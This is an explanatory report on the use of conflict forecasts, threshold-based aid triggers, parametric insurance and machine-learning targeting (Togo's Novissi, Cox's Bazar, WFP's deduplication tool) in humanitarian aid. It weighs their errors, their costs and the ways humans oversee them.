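The figure for Palestine and Israel is an upper limit, calculated by subtracting Lebanon's deaths from the regional total for the same type of conflict. Pakistan's is a lower limit because it includes only combatants.

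The forecast's clearest miss was Lebanon. It was not among the ten countries with the highest predicted death tolls, so its full-year forecast could not have been higher than the tenth country's, but more than three times that many people died there in six months. Iran was not in the top ten either. The United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026, and a blog post by heltaher reports that 1,937 people were killed in Iran and 1,238 in Lebanon in the first 31 days. A personal blog is a weak source, but UCDP's count for Lebanon is similar, at 1,389 deaths by the end of March.

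The list rightly included Pakistan and Nigeria, but deaths in both are on course to far exceed the forecasts. The forecasts for Yemen and for Palestine and Israel were much too high. PRIO had already lowered its estimate for Palestine and Israel, partly because of the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025, but deaths fell far more than it predicted.

It is too early to judge the forecasts for Ukraine and Sudan because preliminary death counts there can be far too low. PRIO's December figures showed 59,600 deaths in Ukraine in 2025 up to October. UCDP later recorded 94,700 deaths in the Russia–Ukraine war for the full year, a larger increase than two more months at the same rate would produce. The forecast of 28,300 deaths therefore implied a fall of about 70% from the 2025 total. PRIO notes that the model allows for the possibility that the war ends, and that its estimates tend to be conservative.

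PRIO also points out that VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Since wars tend to last, copying the previous year's top ten would also get many of them right. The two figures are useful evidence, but the model's value depends on how much better it does than that list, which they do not show on their own.

### Objections and replies

Critics can reasonably argue that wars are too rare and too dependent on individual decisions to predict. No data on poverty or past violence could have revealed when the United States and Israel would attack Iran. Violence can also rise suddenly on a smaller scale. UCDP recorded no deaths in Mauritania in the first three months of 2026, but 150 by the end of June.

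Forecasters reply that they estimate risks and do not claim to know what will happen. Their models are also better at ranking places than at predicting death tolls. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), both VIEWS and a newer model called HydraNet did much better than a forecast of "no change" at identifying where violence would occur. The "no change" forecast remained competitive on the Brier score, which measures errors in the predicted probabilities. An agency choosing which ten districts to visit first can use a good ranking even if the numbers behind it are rough.

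Researchers disagree about how far ahead conflict can be forecast. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests a model on six-month periods and argues that the rise and fall of violence probably can't be predicted reliably 12 months ahead. VIEWS publishes forecasts up to 36 months ahead. Longer forecasts can still show which countries will probably remain dangerous, but a manager should give no weight to a predicted rise in a particular month two years away.

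It is also hard to explain to a manager why the risk in a district has doubled when 21 models contribute to the forecast. The reason matters because an agency would prepare differently for election riots than for an advancing army. Even a list of the most important inputs can mislead. CAST uses infant mortality as a rough sign of how developed an area is, so finding that input high on the list would not show that a vaccination campaign would reduce the fighting.

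*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) presents a forecasting model designed to be easier to interpret and tests it against VIEWS. Canada's defence department asks teams in its forecasting contest to provide machine-generated explanations with their forecasts. Simpler models may help more. If most of the accuracy comes from conflict history, a model that uses little other data loses only some accuracy, and users can check its reasoning against a list of recent attacks.

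A forecast can change what it predicts. If a warning brings mediators to a town and they prevent an attack, the forecast will look like a false alarm. A high-risk forecast could also do harm by prompting aid agencies to leave a district, which might remove witnesses whose presence had restrained an armed group. Since the forecasts are public, armed groups can read them too.

Hegre replies that forecasts are "best-estimate scenarios, not certainties", and that diplomacy, peacebuilding and aid can all change the course of a conflict. That is true, but it makes errors harder to interpret, because a forecaster can attribute almost any false alarm to successful prevention. To tell forecasting errors from prevented conflicts, researchers would need to know who acted on which forecast. PRIO says that several organisations working in crises use VIEWS as one source of information for decisions, but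 that political sensitivities prevent it from finding out what role the forecasts play.

For now, warnings that nobody acts on, like the early one about El Fasher, are probably the bigger problem.

### What a 20% risk means

If VIEWS gives a 20% risk for next month in the square where an agency has its warehouse, there is a 20% chance that at least one person will die in state-based fighting somewhere in that square, which covers about 3,000 square kilometres. The figure is not the chance that someone will attack the warehouse or that the road will close, and it excludes massacres of civilians.

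If the forecasts are well calibrated, there will be a death that month in about 20 of every 100 squares rated at 20% risk. What happens in one square in one month therefore can't prove the forecast right or wrong. The manager can judge it only by looking at many forecasts, for instance by asking the VIEWS team how often deaths followed in the past when the risk was about 20%.

Whether 20% is high depends on the place. The average across the squares that VIEWS covers is about 1%, so 20% is a serious warning in a normally peaceful area, but it would be a sign of unusual calm where fighting kills people in most months. ACLED's dashboard makes this comparison easier by showing each CAST forecast next to the area's recent average.

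If the risk stays at 20% for six months and the months are independent, the chance of at least one month with a death is 74%. In practice, violent months cluster, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 20%. A manager signing a one-year warehouse lease should not rely on the risk for a single month.

The forecast also can't determine what the agency should do. Suppose moving the stock early costs $10,000, and flying in replacements if the road closes costs $80,000. If the road closed in every month with a death, a 20% risk of a death would mean an expected loss of $16,000, and moving the stock would be worth it. If the road closed in only half of those months, the expected loss would be $8,000, and it would be cheaper to wait. VIEWS does not estimate how likely the road is to close in a month with a death. The best source for that may be a driver who has used the road for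 years.

Even then, money may be the wrong measure. If the warehouse holds food for malnourished children who could not survive a two-week delay, a manager might move the food at a risk of 5%. Staff usually make such choices case by case, and the forecast is only one of the things they consider. However, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is working with the VIEWS team on a fund in which conflict forecasts would help to trigger payments.

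## Releasing aid when a forecast crosses a threshold

In anticipatory action, aid organisations agree beforehand what they will do if a forecast reaches a certain value, called the trigger. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Plan for Drought in Somalia* (2020) lists three parts: a forecast tied to a clear decision process, activities agreed in advance and money agreed in advance. Anticipatory action differs from even very fast emergency aid, which starts only after the disaster has struck.

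In 2025, organisations had 262 active plans to release aid when a forecast crossed a threshold, but only a small fraction dealt with conflict, according to Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems*. The best-documented case is a flood in Bangladesh. The forecasts there came from river models, but a trigger works the same way when the forecast comes from machine learning.

### A flood plan from start to finish

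In June 2020 UN agencies and the Red Crescent agreed a plan for five districts along the Jamuna River. *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), the plan document, sets two triggers at one gauging station:

1. Readiness. Forecasts made 10 days ahead give a chance of more than 50% that the flow will exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days. A flood of this size comes about once in five years.
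2. Activation. The government's five-day forecast shows the river rising 0.85 metres above the official danger level.

OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data tested the triggers by comparing floods since 1987 with what the models would have predicted. Both triggers would have fired in 40% of cases, only the readiness trigger in 30%, and only the activation trigger in 30%. Three out of seven readiness alerts therefore would not have been followed by activation, and the same share of activations would have come without the agencies' 10 days' notice.

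The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) set aside $5.34 million, most of it for cash payments by the World Food Programme. The rest would pay for animal feed, waterproof storage, and health and hygiene kits. The UN's emergency relief coordinator approved the plan on 26 June, and CERF prepared its approval letters. A Red Crescent team logged the forecasts twice a day and would report a trigger by email and WhatsApp. CERF would then send the letters at once. The UN's senior official in Bangladesh could call a meeting to coordinate the work, but not to reconsider whether to pay.

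The readiness trigger fired on 4 July, eight days after the approval. CERF released $5.2 million, and WFP began phoning households on existing lists. The activation trigger followed on 11 July, and WFP sent the first payments on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the station. Each household received 4,500 taka (about $53), enough for roughly two weeks' food. After the 2019 flood, CERF-funded cash arrived 100 days after the peak, so the plan delivered money more than three months sooner.

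The last step, paying households, was less successful. WFP had planned to pay 55,500 households with CERF's money but paid 23,434, because it could pay only people with a working account at bKash, the one mobile-money company it had hired. The agencies prepared an up-to-date register before repeating the scheme in 2024, according to the Center for Global Development's *Cash Before Calamity*.

The account problem did let researchers measure what the cash achieved. In *The Importance of Being Early?*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) compared households that WFP paid with others on the same lists that had no working bKash account. They surveyed about 9,000 households by phone 10 to 12 weeks later, and a smaller group after five months.

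| Outcome | Not paid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| An adult went a full day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Moved livestock to safety before the peak | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate three meals on the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, out of 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The largest effect, on days without food, is also the least certain, because people had to remember in December what they had eaten in July. The study was not a randomised trial, and the households that received payments were slightly better educated. They may also have differed in wealth, which the researchers could not check.

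It also compared early cash with no cash, so it can't show that early cash works better than late cash. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) tested that directly in Bangladesh and Nepal by randomly giving some households money within days of a flood and others the same sum later. WFP paid $117 per household in the Nepal trial in 2022 and reports that early payment improved food security and mental health. This is good evidence for paying quickly, but the evidence for paying before a flood is weaker and rests mainly on the finding that paid households did more to prepare.

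### What two trigger levels cost

A forecast usually becomes more certain as a flood approaches, so an agency that waits for certainty loses time to act. *Managing basis risks effectively* (Thompson and Gibbins, 2026) illustrates this with triggers of 75% and 90%. If the forecast probabilities are accurate, one alert in four is a false alarm at 75% and one in ten at 90%. But these figures don't show how many floods each trigger misses, which an agency needs to know before choosing one.

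Suppose a river has 20 severe floods in 100 seasons. Each release of early aid costs $5 million and prevents $15 million of harm if a flood follows. If the trigger is a forecast 75% chance of flooding, 16 alerts come in time to act, and floods follow 12 of them. If the trigger is 90%, only 10 alerts come in time, and floods follow nine. The forecast reaches 90% for three more floods, but too late to send cash.

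A false alarm wastes $5 million. A missed flood costs $10 million, which is the $15 million of avoidable harm minus the $5 million the agency did not spend. The last column repeats the calculation for aid that prevents only $8 million of harm, so each missed flood costs $3 million.

| Trigger | False alarms | Missed floods | Cost of errors if aid prevents $15 million of harm | Cost of errors if aid prevents $8 million of harm |
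|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 | 8 | $100 million | $44 million |
| 90% | 1 | 11 | $115 million | $38 million |

With these numbers, the lower trigger is better if early aid prevents more than $10 million of harm, which is twice the aid's cost. If it prevents less, the higher trigger is better.

The cost of a false alarm also depends on the kind of aid. Pople and colleagues point out that cash sent before a flood that never comes still goes to poor families. An unnecessary evacuation has no similar benefit. If half of the cash does some good, a false alarm costs only $2.5 million. The totals in the last column then become $34 million and $35.5 million, which makes the lower trigger the better choice.

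These calculations average results over 100 seasons, which is appropriate for a fund but not for a single village. Thompson and Gibbins explain that an insurer can offset a bad result in one place with a good one elsewhere, but people who lose their homes in a flood the forecast missed can't. One remedy is to take cheap steps, such as checking lists and warning people, when confidence in the forecast is low, and expensive steps later, when it is higher. Bangladesh's two triggers worked this way.

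### A drought plan with no drought

OCHA's Somalia plan shows what can go wrong when a trigger measures something broader than the danger it was meant to detect. The plan uses the IPC scale of food insecurity, on which phase 3 is a crisis and phase 4 an emergency. It releases money if the projected share of people in phase 3 or worse exceeds 20%, "AND" will rise by a further 5%, "OR" the share in phase 4 or worse reaches 2.5%.

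That wording has two meanings. Suppose that experts project 15% of people in phase 3 or worse, including 3% in phase 4 or worse. The fund pays if the last condition is enough by itself, but not if the 20% condition must always hold. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action* gives the stricter reading. Staff who meet on the day can resolve the ambiguity, but in an automatic rule, the way the conditions are grouped could decide whether people receive aid.

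The trigger fired in June 2020 and released $15 million. OCHA reports that the projected hunger was caused by COVID-19, locusts and flooding, not drought. The planned activities, however, included drought-tolerant seeds and repairs to water points. OCHA's review found that the lack of a drought-specific trigger caused ambiguity.

Releasing the money was still probably right, since people faced hunger whatever its cause. A strict official with a veto might have blocked it because there was no drought. It seems better to release the money automatically and let staff change how it is spent. The trigger fired again in 2021, this time with poor rains among the causes. Experts projected that 21.5% of people would be in phase 3 or worse and 3.2% in phase 4, and CERF released $20 million to help 661,166 people.

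### Forecasting who will flee

Triggers for releasing aid ahead of conflict are harder to write, partly because the forecasts are weaker. In *Assessing the technical feasibility of conflict prediction for anticipatory action*, the Centre for Humanitarian Data found too little justification for relying on prediction models alone. The models are known to be weak at predicting new conflicts, and the link between predicted conflict and humanitarian need was unclear.

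The Danish Refugee Council forecasts displacement directly, using Foresight, a model it developed with IBM. The model uses 148 indicators, such as violence, food prices and the quality of government, to predict the total number of displaced people from a country one to three years ahead. The council's *Future Displacement Forecasts* (2023) gives an average error of 19% across 188 forecasts. Half of the forecasts were off by less than 10%. About 60% of the forecasts for the coming year were too low.

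A 19% error in the total number of displaced people can mean a much larger error in the number newly displaced, because most people who are displaced this year were already displaced last year. In a hypothetical example, a country has 1 million displaced people, and a model predicts 1.1 million for next year, but the actual number is 1.25 million. The error is 12% of the total, but the model missed 150,000 of the 250,000 newly displaced people, or 60%. An agency planning supplies of tents and water needs to know the error for newly displaced people.

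The 2026 forecast has the same problem. It predicts that the number of displaced people will rise by 4.2 million from 117.3 million by the end of 2027, an increase of less than 4%. Its data stopped at the end of 2025, so it left out the war in the Middle East, which had displaced one in five people in Lebanon by April, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Aid group warns forced displacements to soar by 4.2 million by 2027* (2026). The model also missed the effect of Russia's invasion on displacement from Ukraine in 2022.

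A yearly national figure is too coarse to guide the release of aid to a particular district. The Danish Refugee Council is therefore expanding a system with two triggers. An AI-supported model identifies districts where it forecasts unusually large increases in displacement. Residents then watch for signs that have preceded violence before, such as blocked roads, disrupted markets or more armed men. In June 2026, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) announced a grant to extend the work to Nigeria and Colombia. The aim is to spot risks three to four months ahead.

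The two triggers make up for each other's weaknesses. The model can compare many districts months ahead but may miss that traders stopped coming to a market last week. The residents know that, but may have no money to act on it. According to the Anticipation Hub article, co-written by Danish Refugee Council staff, households often sell their belongings or take on debt when they expect trouble. If aid requires both triggers, though, a failure of either one can hold it back.

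### Insurance that pays on a forecast

VIEWS and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) are developing a method of parametric insurance for food crises caused by conflict (VIEWS, 2026). Parametric insurance pays an agreed sum when a chosen number crosses a threshold, in this case a conflict forecast. Unlike ordinary insurance, it doesn't require anyone to assess losses before it pays, so nobody would have to inspect crops in a war zone. A VIEWS researcher presented the work at an FAO conference in Rome in April 2026, and VIEWS describes it as preliminary.

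Suppose a policy pays $10 million when the forecast for a country crosses a set level, and the insurer expects this to happen once in 20 years. The average payout would be $500,000 a year, and the insurer must charge more than that to cover its costs. If the forecast instead crosses the level once in 10 years, the average payout doubles. Thompson and Gibbins note that insurers limit this risk by signing short contracts, which they can reprice as evidence comes in. The agency then risks losing its cover, or paying much more for it, just as a country becomes more dangerous.

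A larger problem is that VIEWS predicts conflict deaths, which are a poor measure of hunger. A battle between two armies in a desert could trigger a payment while markets stay open. A siege can starve a city for months with few battle deaths, and the policy might pay nothing. To avoid this, VIEWS and FAO will have to show which forecast values have come before food crises, and how often.

Insurance also leaves little room for people to intervene. Thompson and Gibbins explain that markets need triggers that are objective, measurable and fixed in a contract. An insurer can't easily set a price if a committee may later decide whether the situation deserves a payout. If FAO wants private investors to carry part of the risk, it will have to give up most of its discretion over payouts when a crisis occurs.

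### A forecast that releases nothing

WFP's HungerMap Live leaves that discretion in place. The platform combines data on food insecurity, weather, prices and conflict for more than 90 countries. A new version, released in April 2026, uses AI to predict where hunger may get worse. In Somalia, staff used it to identify urgent need in Burhakaba district, where WFP then gave food to 48,000 people and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children, according to allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026).

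That aid was not triggered by a threshold. WFP staff in Somalia use the platform to help choose which communities to reach first and what to give them, but they still need to assess conditions on the ground. The platform also provides no funding. WFP can reach only one in 10 Somalis who need help, and its office was short of $192 million for the period to January 2027. Malnourished children were already filling Burhakaba's medical centres, so the warning did not prevent the crisis there, though it may have kept the crisis from getting worse.

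*CERES* (2026) describes another hunger-warning system whose output is also advisory. Its designers chose the weights in its formula themselves, and changing those weights by 20% moved four of 43 regions to a different alert level. An automatic payment that depended on such a choice would be hard to defend.

### Deciding beforehand or on the day

Automatic triggers exist to remove delay and political discretion. Officials may hesitate because a donor is tired of appeals or a government denies that it has a crisis, and a fixed rule gives them no chance to. It also removes their chance to notice that the rule is wrong. There are three main ways to divide the decision between the rule and the people:

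| | Binding trigger | Trigger with a human veto | Advisory forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody responds | The fund pays | The fund pays after a deadline | Nobody gets paid |
| Main advantage | Speed, and little room for politics | People can stop an obvious error | People can use any information |
| Main danger | Paying on bad data | Delay and political pressure | Ignored warnings |

A veto puts a human on the loop, and an advisory forecast keeps a human in the loop. With a binding trigger, the release is autonomous, but people control it by setting the goal and the limits in advance. In Bangladesh they chose the river level, the sum and the activities, and had weeks to argue about them. That can be better control than a rushed approval, but it depends on who took part in those decisions, because a villager who might have objected to the trigger can't do so once the river is rising.

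The advisory approach has the worst record where governments don't want to act, as the ignored warning about El Fasher shows. But it can handle events that nobody wrote a rule for. The Start Fund, an emergency fund run by a network of aid organisations, leaves the decision to a rotating committee. Thompson and Gibbins list alerts for a disease outbreak in Madagascar and a rise in border crossings in Costa Rica. Decisions made this way are slower and less consistent, however.

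A veto can use up the time that the forecast gained. If WFP had waited three days for approval in July 2020, its first payments would have gone out on the day of the forecast peak. The veto therefore needs a short deadline, and the fund must pay if nobody objects by then. The veto should also be limited to reasons listed in advance, such as a broken gauge or a payment that would put recipients in danger, so that nobody can block a payment for political reasons.

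A veto also corrects only false alarms, because it cannot start a payment that the trigger missed. In 2016 the African Risk Capacity, an insurance scheme for African governments, failed to pay for a drought in Malawi, partly because its model used the wrong information about which crops farmers had planted. A binding trigger therefore needs a second fund that people can release on their own judgement when the trigger misses a disaster.

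For floods with good forecasts, it seems best to require that the money be released once the forecast crosses the threshold, because releasing it by mistake does fairly little harm compared with delay. Conflict forecasts are weaker, which justifies allowing a veto on narrow grounds and with a short deadline. Aid that could expose people to attack needs a person's approval every time, even if that makes it slower.

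### When a party to the conflict can change the number

People can influence the measurements that determine whether a threshold has been crossed. A bond meant to give Mexico quick disaster money paid nothing after a hurricane in 2014 and a reduced sum after another in 2015. Both results depended on estimates of air pressure in the storm, and a private storm chaser's readings strongly influenced those estimates. Thompson and Gibbins do not suggest that he cheated, but they warn that an insurer or its client could send someone to take extra readings and report them only if they helped.

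Conflict data can be manipulated in far more ways. An army that wants to hide an offensive can cut phone lines and expel reporters, which may keep the recorded violence below the threshold for releasing aid. A local leader who wants aid can exaggerate the number of armed men near the market. Even honest residents have a reason to report more danger once they know reports bring cash.

A government may also object to the forecast itself. A public plan to prepare for mass flight from a province implies that the government will lose control of the province or attack it. Officials could refuse visas or close roads, and armed groups could treat residents who report warning signs as spies. In Bangladesh, the government's flood centre supplied the forecast that released the cash, but a government at war can't be a neutral source for a conflict trigger. The UN still usually needs that government's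 permission to work in the country.

Using several independent sources makes a trigger harder to manipulate, especially if some of them, such as satellite images, don't depend on either side. It also helps if the people who record the data have no involvement in the payouts. One US hurricane forecaster told a reporter that he had avoided learning how such bonds pay out. Agencies could also keep a district's exact trigger secret, but then residents couldn't check whether the fund had kept its promise.

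## Choosing who receives aid

Once a fund has released money, somebody has to decide which families get it. Rich countries usually check people's incomes, but in poor countries most people farm or work informally, and the state has no record of what they earn. An aid agency must therefore visit households, ask neighbours, pick whole areas or find some other sign of poverty, such as the phone records Togo used in 2020.

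### How Togo's Novissi programme chose people

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, went into lockdown soon after its first COVID-19 cases. In April 2020 the government launched a cash programme called Novissi. People registered by dialling a code on any mobile phone and received the money by phone. The programme first paid about 510,000 informal workers, such as hairdressers and taxi drivers, around the capital, Lomé. It identified them from the voter register, which lists occupations.

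The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, together with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash. It had no list of poor households, and the last census, in 2011, had not asked about wealth. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method they developed for this stage:

1. Choosing areas. The team took existing estimates of wealth, which software had made from satellite images for every 2.4 km square of the country. It averaged them for each of Togo's 397 cantons, the smallest administrative units. The programme covered the 100 poorest.
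2. Surveying. In September 2020 interviewers phoned people who seemed to live in those cantons and questioned 8,915 of them about their households and belongings. A formula turned the answers into an estimate of daily consumption, meaning the value of what a person eats and uses.
3. Training. Togo's two phone companies supplied records of calls, texts, mobile data and mobile money. The researchers replaced the phone numbers with codes and calculated around 1,000 measures for each phone, such as how many people its owner contacted and from which masts. A decision-tree model, the type that VIEWS also uses, learned which patterns went with low consumption.
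4. Scoring. The model estimated the consumption of every subscriber who had recently made a call or sent a text.
5. Paying. People in the 100 cantons registered from November, and those with the lowest scores received money.

The programme could afford to pay only 29% of the people who registered, so "eligible" meant belonging to the poorest 29%. In the phone survey, these people lived on less than about $1.18 a day. But 53% of those surveyed fell below the extreme poverty line of $1.43, and 76% below the international poverty line of $1.90, so many very poor people did not count as eligible.

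Officials set the goal and the limits, the first two of the four places where people can exercise control. Software then applied both to each person.

### What the errors mean for 100 families

The exclusion error is the share of eligible people whom a selection method leaves out. In Novissi's rural programme, the phone model's exclusion error was 53%. If 100 people were eligible and the programme had 100 places, the model would select 47 of them and miss the other 53. The remaining 53 places would go to people who were less poor, so the number wrongly included would equal the number wrongly left out.

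Aiken and colleagues compared the model with other methods. They used the phone survey to test the actual rural programme, and a face-to-face survey from 2018 and 2019 to simulate a nationwide one.

| Selection method | Missed per 100, rural programme | Missed per 100, nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53 | 50 |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (large districts) | 61 | 55 |
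| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67 | 52 |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68 | 60 |
| Farm workers first | 59 | 48 |
| Full household survey | No data | 37 |
| Lottery | 70 | 71 |

In the rural programme, the phone model found eight to 14 more eligible families per 100 than selection by area. Across the 60,000 people the programme planned to pay, that is roughly 5,000 to 8,000 more of the very poorest. The government's original rule, which favoured informal workers, would have missed 78 eligible families per 100, more than a lottery would have, but that rule was meant to help people who lost their work in the lockdown.

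The household survey is a proxy means test, in which staff ask every household about its members and possessions and a formula estimates its consumption. Its 37 misses can be compared only with the phone model's 50 in the nationwide figures. They are also a best case, because the researchers tested the formula on the same survey they fitted it to, and such formulas become less accurate as they age. In any case, Togo had neither the time nor the money to build a register of every household during the pandemic.

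In the nationwide simulation, the easily understood rule of giving aid to farm workers did slightly better than a model using 1,000 measures of phone use. A farmer whom the register lists as a tailor can point out the mistake, whereas someone refused aid because of a pattern of night-time calls has no useful way to appeal. However, people would soon learn to call themselves farmers, and in the rural programme, where farmers are common, the rule missed six more families than the model did.

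The rural figure of 53 is less reliable than it looks, for two reasons. Because the phone survey did not measure consumption directly, the researchers judged the model against the formula's estimate, which explains only about half of the variation in consumption, so some of the 53 may not have been among the poorest. The model was also new. When Aiken and colleagues repeated the test with a model and phone records about 18 months old, the share of places that went to eligible people fell by 10% to 14%. That drop nearly cancels the phone model's gain over selection by area, so an agency that wants to keep the gain has to pay for a new survey.

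### People who never reached the model

All 100 families in the comparison have a phone. In the 2018–2019 survey, half of rural adults owned one: 71% of men and 33% of women. Applicants also needed a voter card and a SIM card they had used in the previous months.

People also had to hear about the programme and register. Only about 40% of voters in the chosen cantons tried to register. Of those, 72% succeeded, after an average of four attempts. These obstacles overlap, so multiplying the percentages would overstate how many people were excluded. But about 154,000 people registered in an area with 528,562 voters, so the model ranked fewer than a third of them. Among the poorest people who registered, it identified 61%.

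The researchers also checked whether the model treated groups differently. It did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, or leave out many more members of any one ethnic group, and selecting people by area produced larger gaps between groups. These results are reassuring about the model but less so about the programme, because the test leaves out women without phones. An agency that checks only its software for bias could report equal treatment of men and women while paying far more men.

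### Later tests in Bangladesh and elsewhere

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test of phone-based selection. In 2023 the researchers worked with GiveDirectly on a programme that gave about $300 each to 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar, a district of southern Bangladesh. The programme aimed to reach the poorest 21%. The researchers measured consumption in detail in about 5,000 households and compared several ways of finding the poorest. In one, 12 to 25 residents of a neighbourhood met to rank its households.

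The last column in the table shows how much good each method would have done compared with perfect selection that cost nothing. This measure gives more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer household and subtracts the cost of selection.

| Selection method | Missed per 100 | Cost of each extra household checked | Benefit compared with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey | 48 | $1.25 | 58.5% |
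| Phone model | 68 | Almost nothing | 45.1% |
| Community meeting | 74 | $2.33 | 38.8% |
| Lottery | 79 | Nothing | 32.6% |

Selection by area missed 76 families per 100. The phone model was only 11 families per 100 better than a lottery, compared with 21 in the nationwide simulation for Togo. One likely reason is that Cox's Bazar is a small region where households differ less from one another. Another is that the researchers ranked households without usable phone records last, whereas the Togo figures exclude them. The Cox's Bazar figure is a better guide for an agency that wants to reach everybody. However, only 4% of households there had no phone, and they were not poorer on average than the rest.

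Choosing recipients more accurately costs money that could go to families. In Bangladesh, the household survey would have taken about $178,000 of a $5 million budget and the phone model about $47,000. The survey would have left $229 for each recipient instead of $236, a small reduction given that it would have reached 20 more of every 100 eligible households. In Togo, where a similar sum had to cover twice as many households and the phone model was more accurate, the phone model achieved slightly more of the possible benefit (68.1%) than the survey (65.7%).

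The best way to select recipients depends on how much money a programme has for each household it must check. At $4 per household, the typical cost in earlier research, a programme with $5 million would spend $4 million surveying a million households. With so little money per household, a cheaper but less accurate method helps poor people more. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone-based selection would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

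Those are mostly long-term programmes for poor people, and choosing who receives aid in an emergency is a different problem. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) compared phone-based estimates with survey answers in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, the estimates scored between 0.20 and 0.59 for household possessions and between 0.04 and 0.17 for food security.

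Phone records therefore give some indication of who has been poor for years, but very little of who is hungry now. This is a serious limitation for an agency like WFP. After a flood, a shopkeeper who has lost everything may need food more urgently than a poorer farmer on high ground, but the shopkeeper's past calls still look like those of someone fairly well off. A model might learn to detect sudden changes in how people use their phones, but the four-country study could not test this because it had only one survey from each country.

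The estimates were also less accurate among only rural or only urban people, since part of the model's accuracy comes from telling the two groups apart. Aid agencies often work in a single poor district, where that distinction doesn't help. Selecting people by area loses even more accuracy in such places, which explains how the phone model could do badly in rural Togo and still beat the available alternatives.

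### WFP's search for duplicate records

WFP uses AI more narrowly, to check whether two records belong to the same person. A family that flees twice may register in two towns, with its names spelled differently, and receive two rations. WFP's *Every meal counts* describes a tool that compares names and photographs and flags records that seem to match. A staff member then checks them and decides. "The tool doesn't decide who gets assistance," says Jacqueline Flentge, WFP's acting director in Mali.

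WFP gives the most detail about Mali, where a pilot in 2025 saved more than $431,000 in six months, enough for about 616,000 meals at WFP's estimate of 70 cents each. WFP has since put the tool into regular use in Mali and tried it in seven other countries, including Afghanistan and Somalia. The saving is welcome but small compared with the shortage of money. WFP's *Annual Country Report 2025* (2026) for Mali says the agency had to cut emergency food aid to less than half its average over the past five years.

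A person can add more here than in Novissi, because staff can establish the facts by comparing two photographs or asking the family where else it has registered. In Novissi, an official who met a Togolese farmer could not tell whether she belonged to the poorest 29% or the next 1%.

Even a very accurate tool will flag some people wrongly, because there are so many possible pairs to compare. WFP reached 1.2 million people in Mali in 2025. Comparing each of them with all the others would take about 720 billion comparisons. One false match per billion comparisons would produce 720 wrong flags, and one per 100 million would produce 7,200. The people wrongly flagged would probably include sisters who look alike and share a surname.

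In principle, a wrongly flagged family loses nothing unless the staff member makes the same mistake. But WFP doesn't give an error rate or say whether the family keeps receiving food during the check, whether anyone tells it about the flag, or how it can appeal. These gaps matter because the savings figure counts a wrongly removed family's rations as money saved, so it doesn't show these mistakes.

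Other WFP software leaves fewer decisions to staff. WFP's *Biometric Deduplication*, part of the manual for the agency's SCOPE registration system, describes a program that compares each new person's biometric data with all existing records. The program labels each identity as unique, duplicate or uncertain, and staff decide only the uncertain cases. Somebody still has to choose the scores at which a case counts as certain.

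### A queue that rejects nobody

Nowak proposes that software should queue households for review but never reject any, which would extend WFP's arrangement from checking identity to assessing need. A mistake by the software should then only move a family back in the queue, as long as the money lasts until everyone in it has been reached.

In Nowak's simulation, the allocation software AllotNet planned aid for 400,000 invented households with a budget of $12 million. Of these households, 272,508 could not cover their basic needs. The budget was enough for only 109,650 of them, and the other 162,858 got nothing, though the software had rejected none of them.

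Reviewers could in principle correct this by moving a family up the list. But if each case takes five minutes, ten people working full time would need more than a year to review 272,508 households, and the aid packages in the simulation last three months. In practice, reviewers would start at the top and stop when the money ran out, so they would only consider families the software had already ranked near the top. The section "Whether human review catches errors" covers how well reviewers judge the cases they do see.

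The order in which households receive aid therefore matters a great deal, and in the simulation it did not follow need. Of the 1,000 households that AllotNet scored as most deserving, only 384 received anything. The planner chose aid packages by how much good they did per dollar, and measured good by how far a package closed a household's gap, regardless of how many people lived there. Feeding eight people costs much more than feeding two but counted as no more good, so large families were at a disadvantage.

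For example, one invented household ranked 281st for need and lacked 97% of what it required, but it received nothing because its basic needs cost $272 a month. Another ranked 221,544th and lacked less than 6%, yet it received $5.90 a month because its small gap was cheap to close.

Nowak reports this result and suggests that agencies that aim to reach the poor use the need score to decide who is eligible, and the planner only to design the package. That would help, but counting people instead of households would correct the bias against large families more directly. The exact numbers depend on the invented population, but any system that ranks by benefit per dollar and ignores family size will have the same fault. A reviewer who sees one household at a time could easily approve thousands of cases without noticing the bias.

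An agency that adopts the rule should therefore send reviewers a random sample of households from below the point where the money runs out. It also needs to keep some money back, or the reviewers will find mistakes they can't correct. A reserve of 5% of the $12 million could add about 5,500 households at the average cost in the simulation. EU law requires human oversight when public authorities use AI to judge who may receive essential benefits (see "Rules that require human control").

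### Who should bear the choice

Mukesh Kapila (2026) argues in *AI can bring efficiency to aid delivery* that choosing whom to save is a moral act. A person who does the "cruel arithmetic" at least feels its weight, he argues, whereas an algorithm can ration aid among millions without feeling anything. This objection would hold even if the ranking were perfect. Kapila fears that exhausted agencies will be glad to hand over a burden that people ought to find unbearable.

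He admits that aid workers already turn suffering into scores and spreadsheets, which he calls a kind of AI run by hand. An AI ranking system therefore differs from current practice in degree. A manager who approves the budget for one may never see the names of the people it removes, which she could still see if she removed them from a spreadsheet herself.

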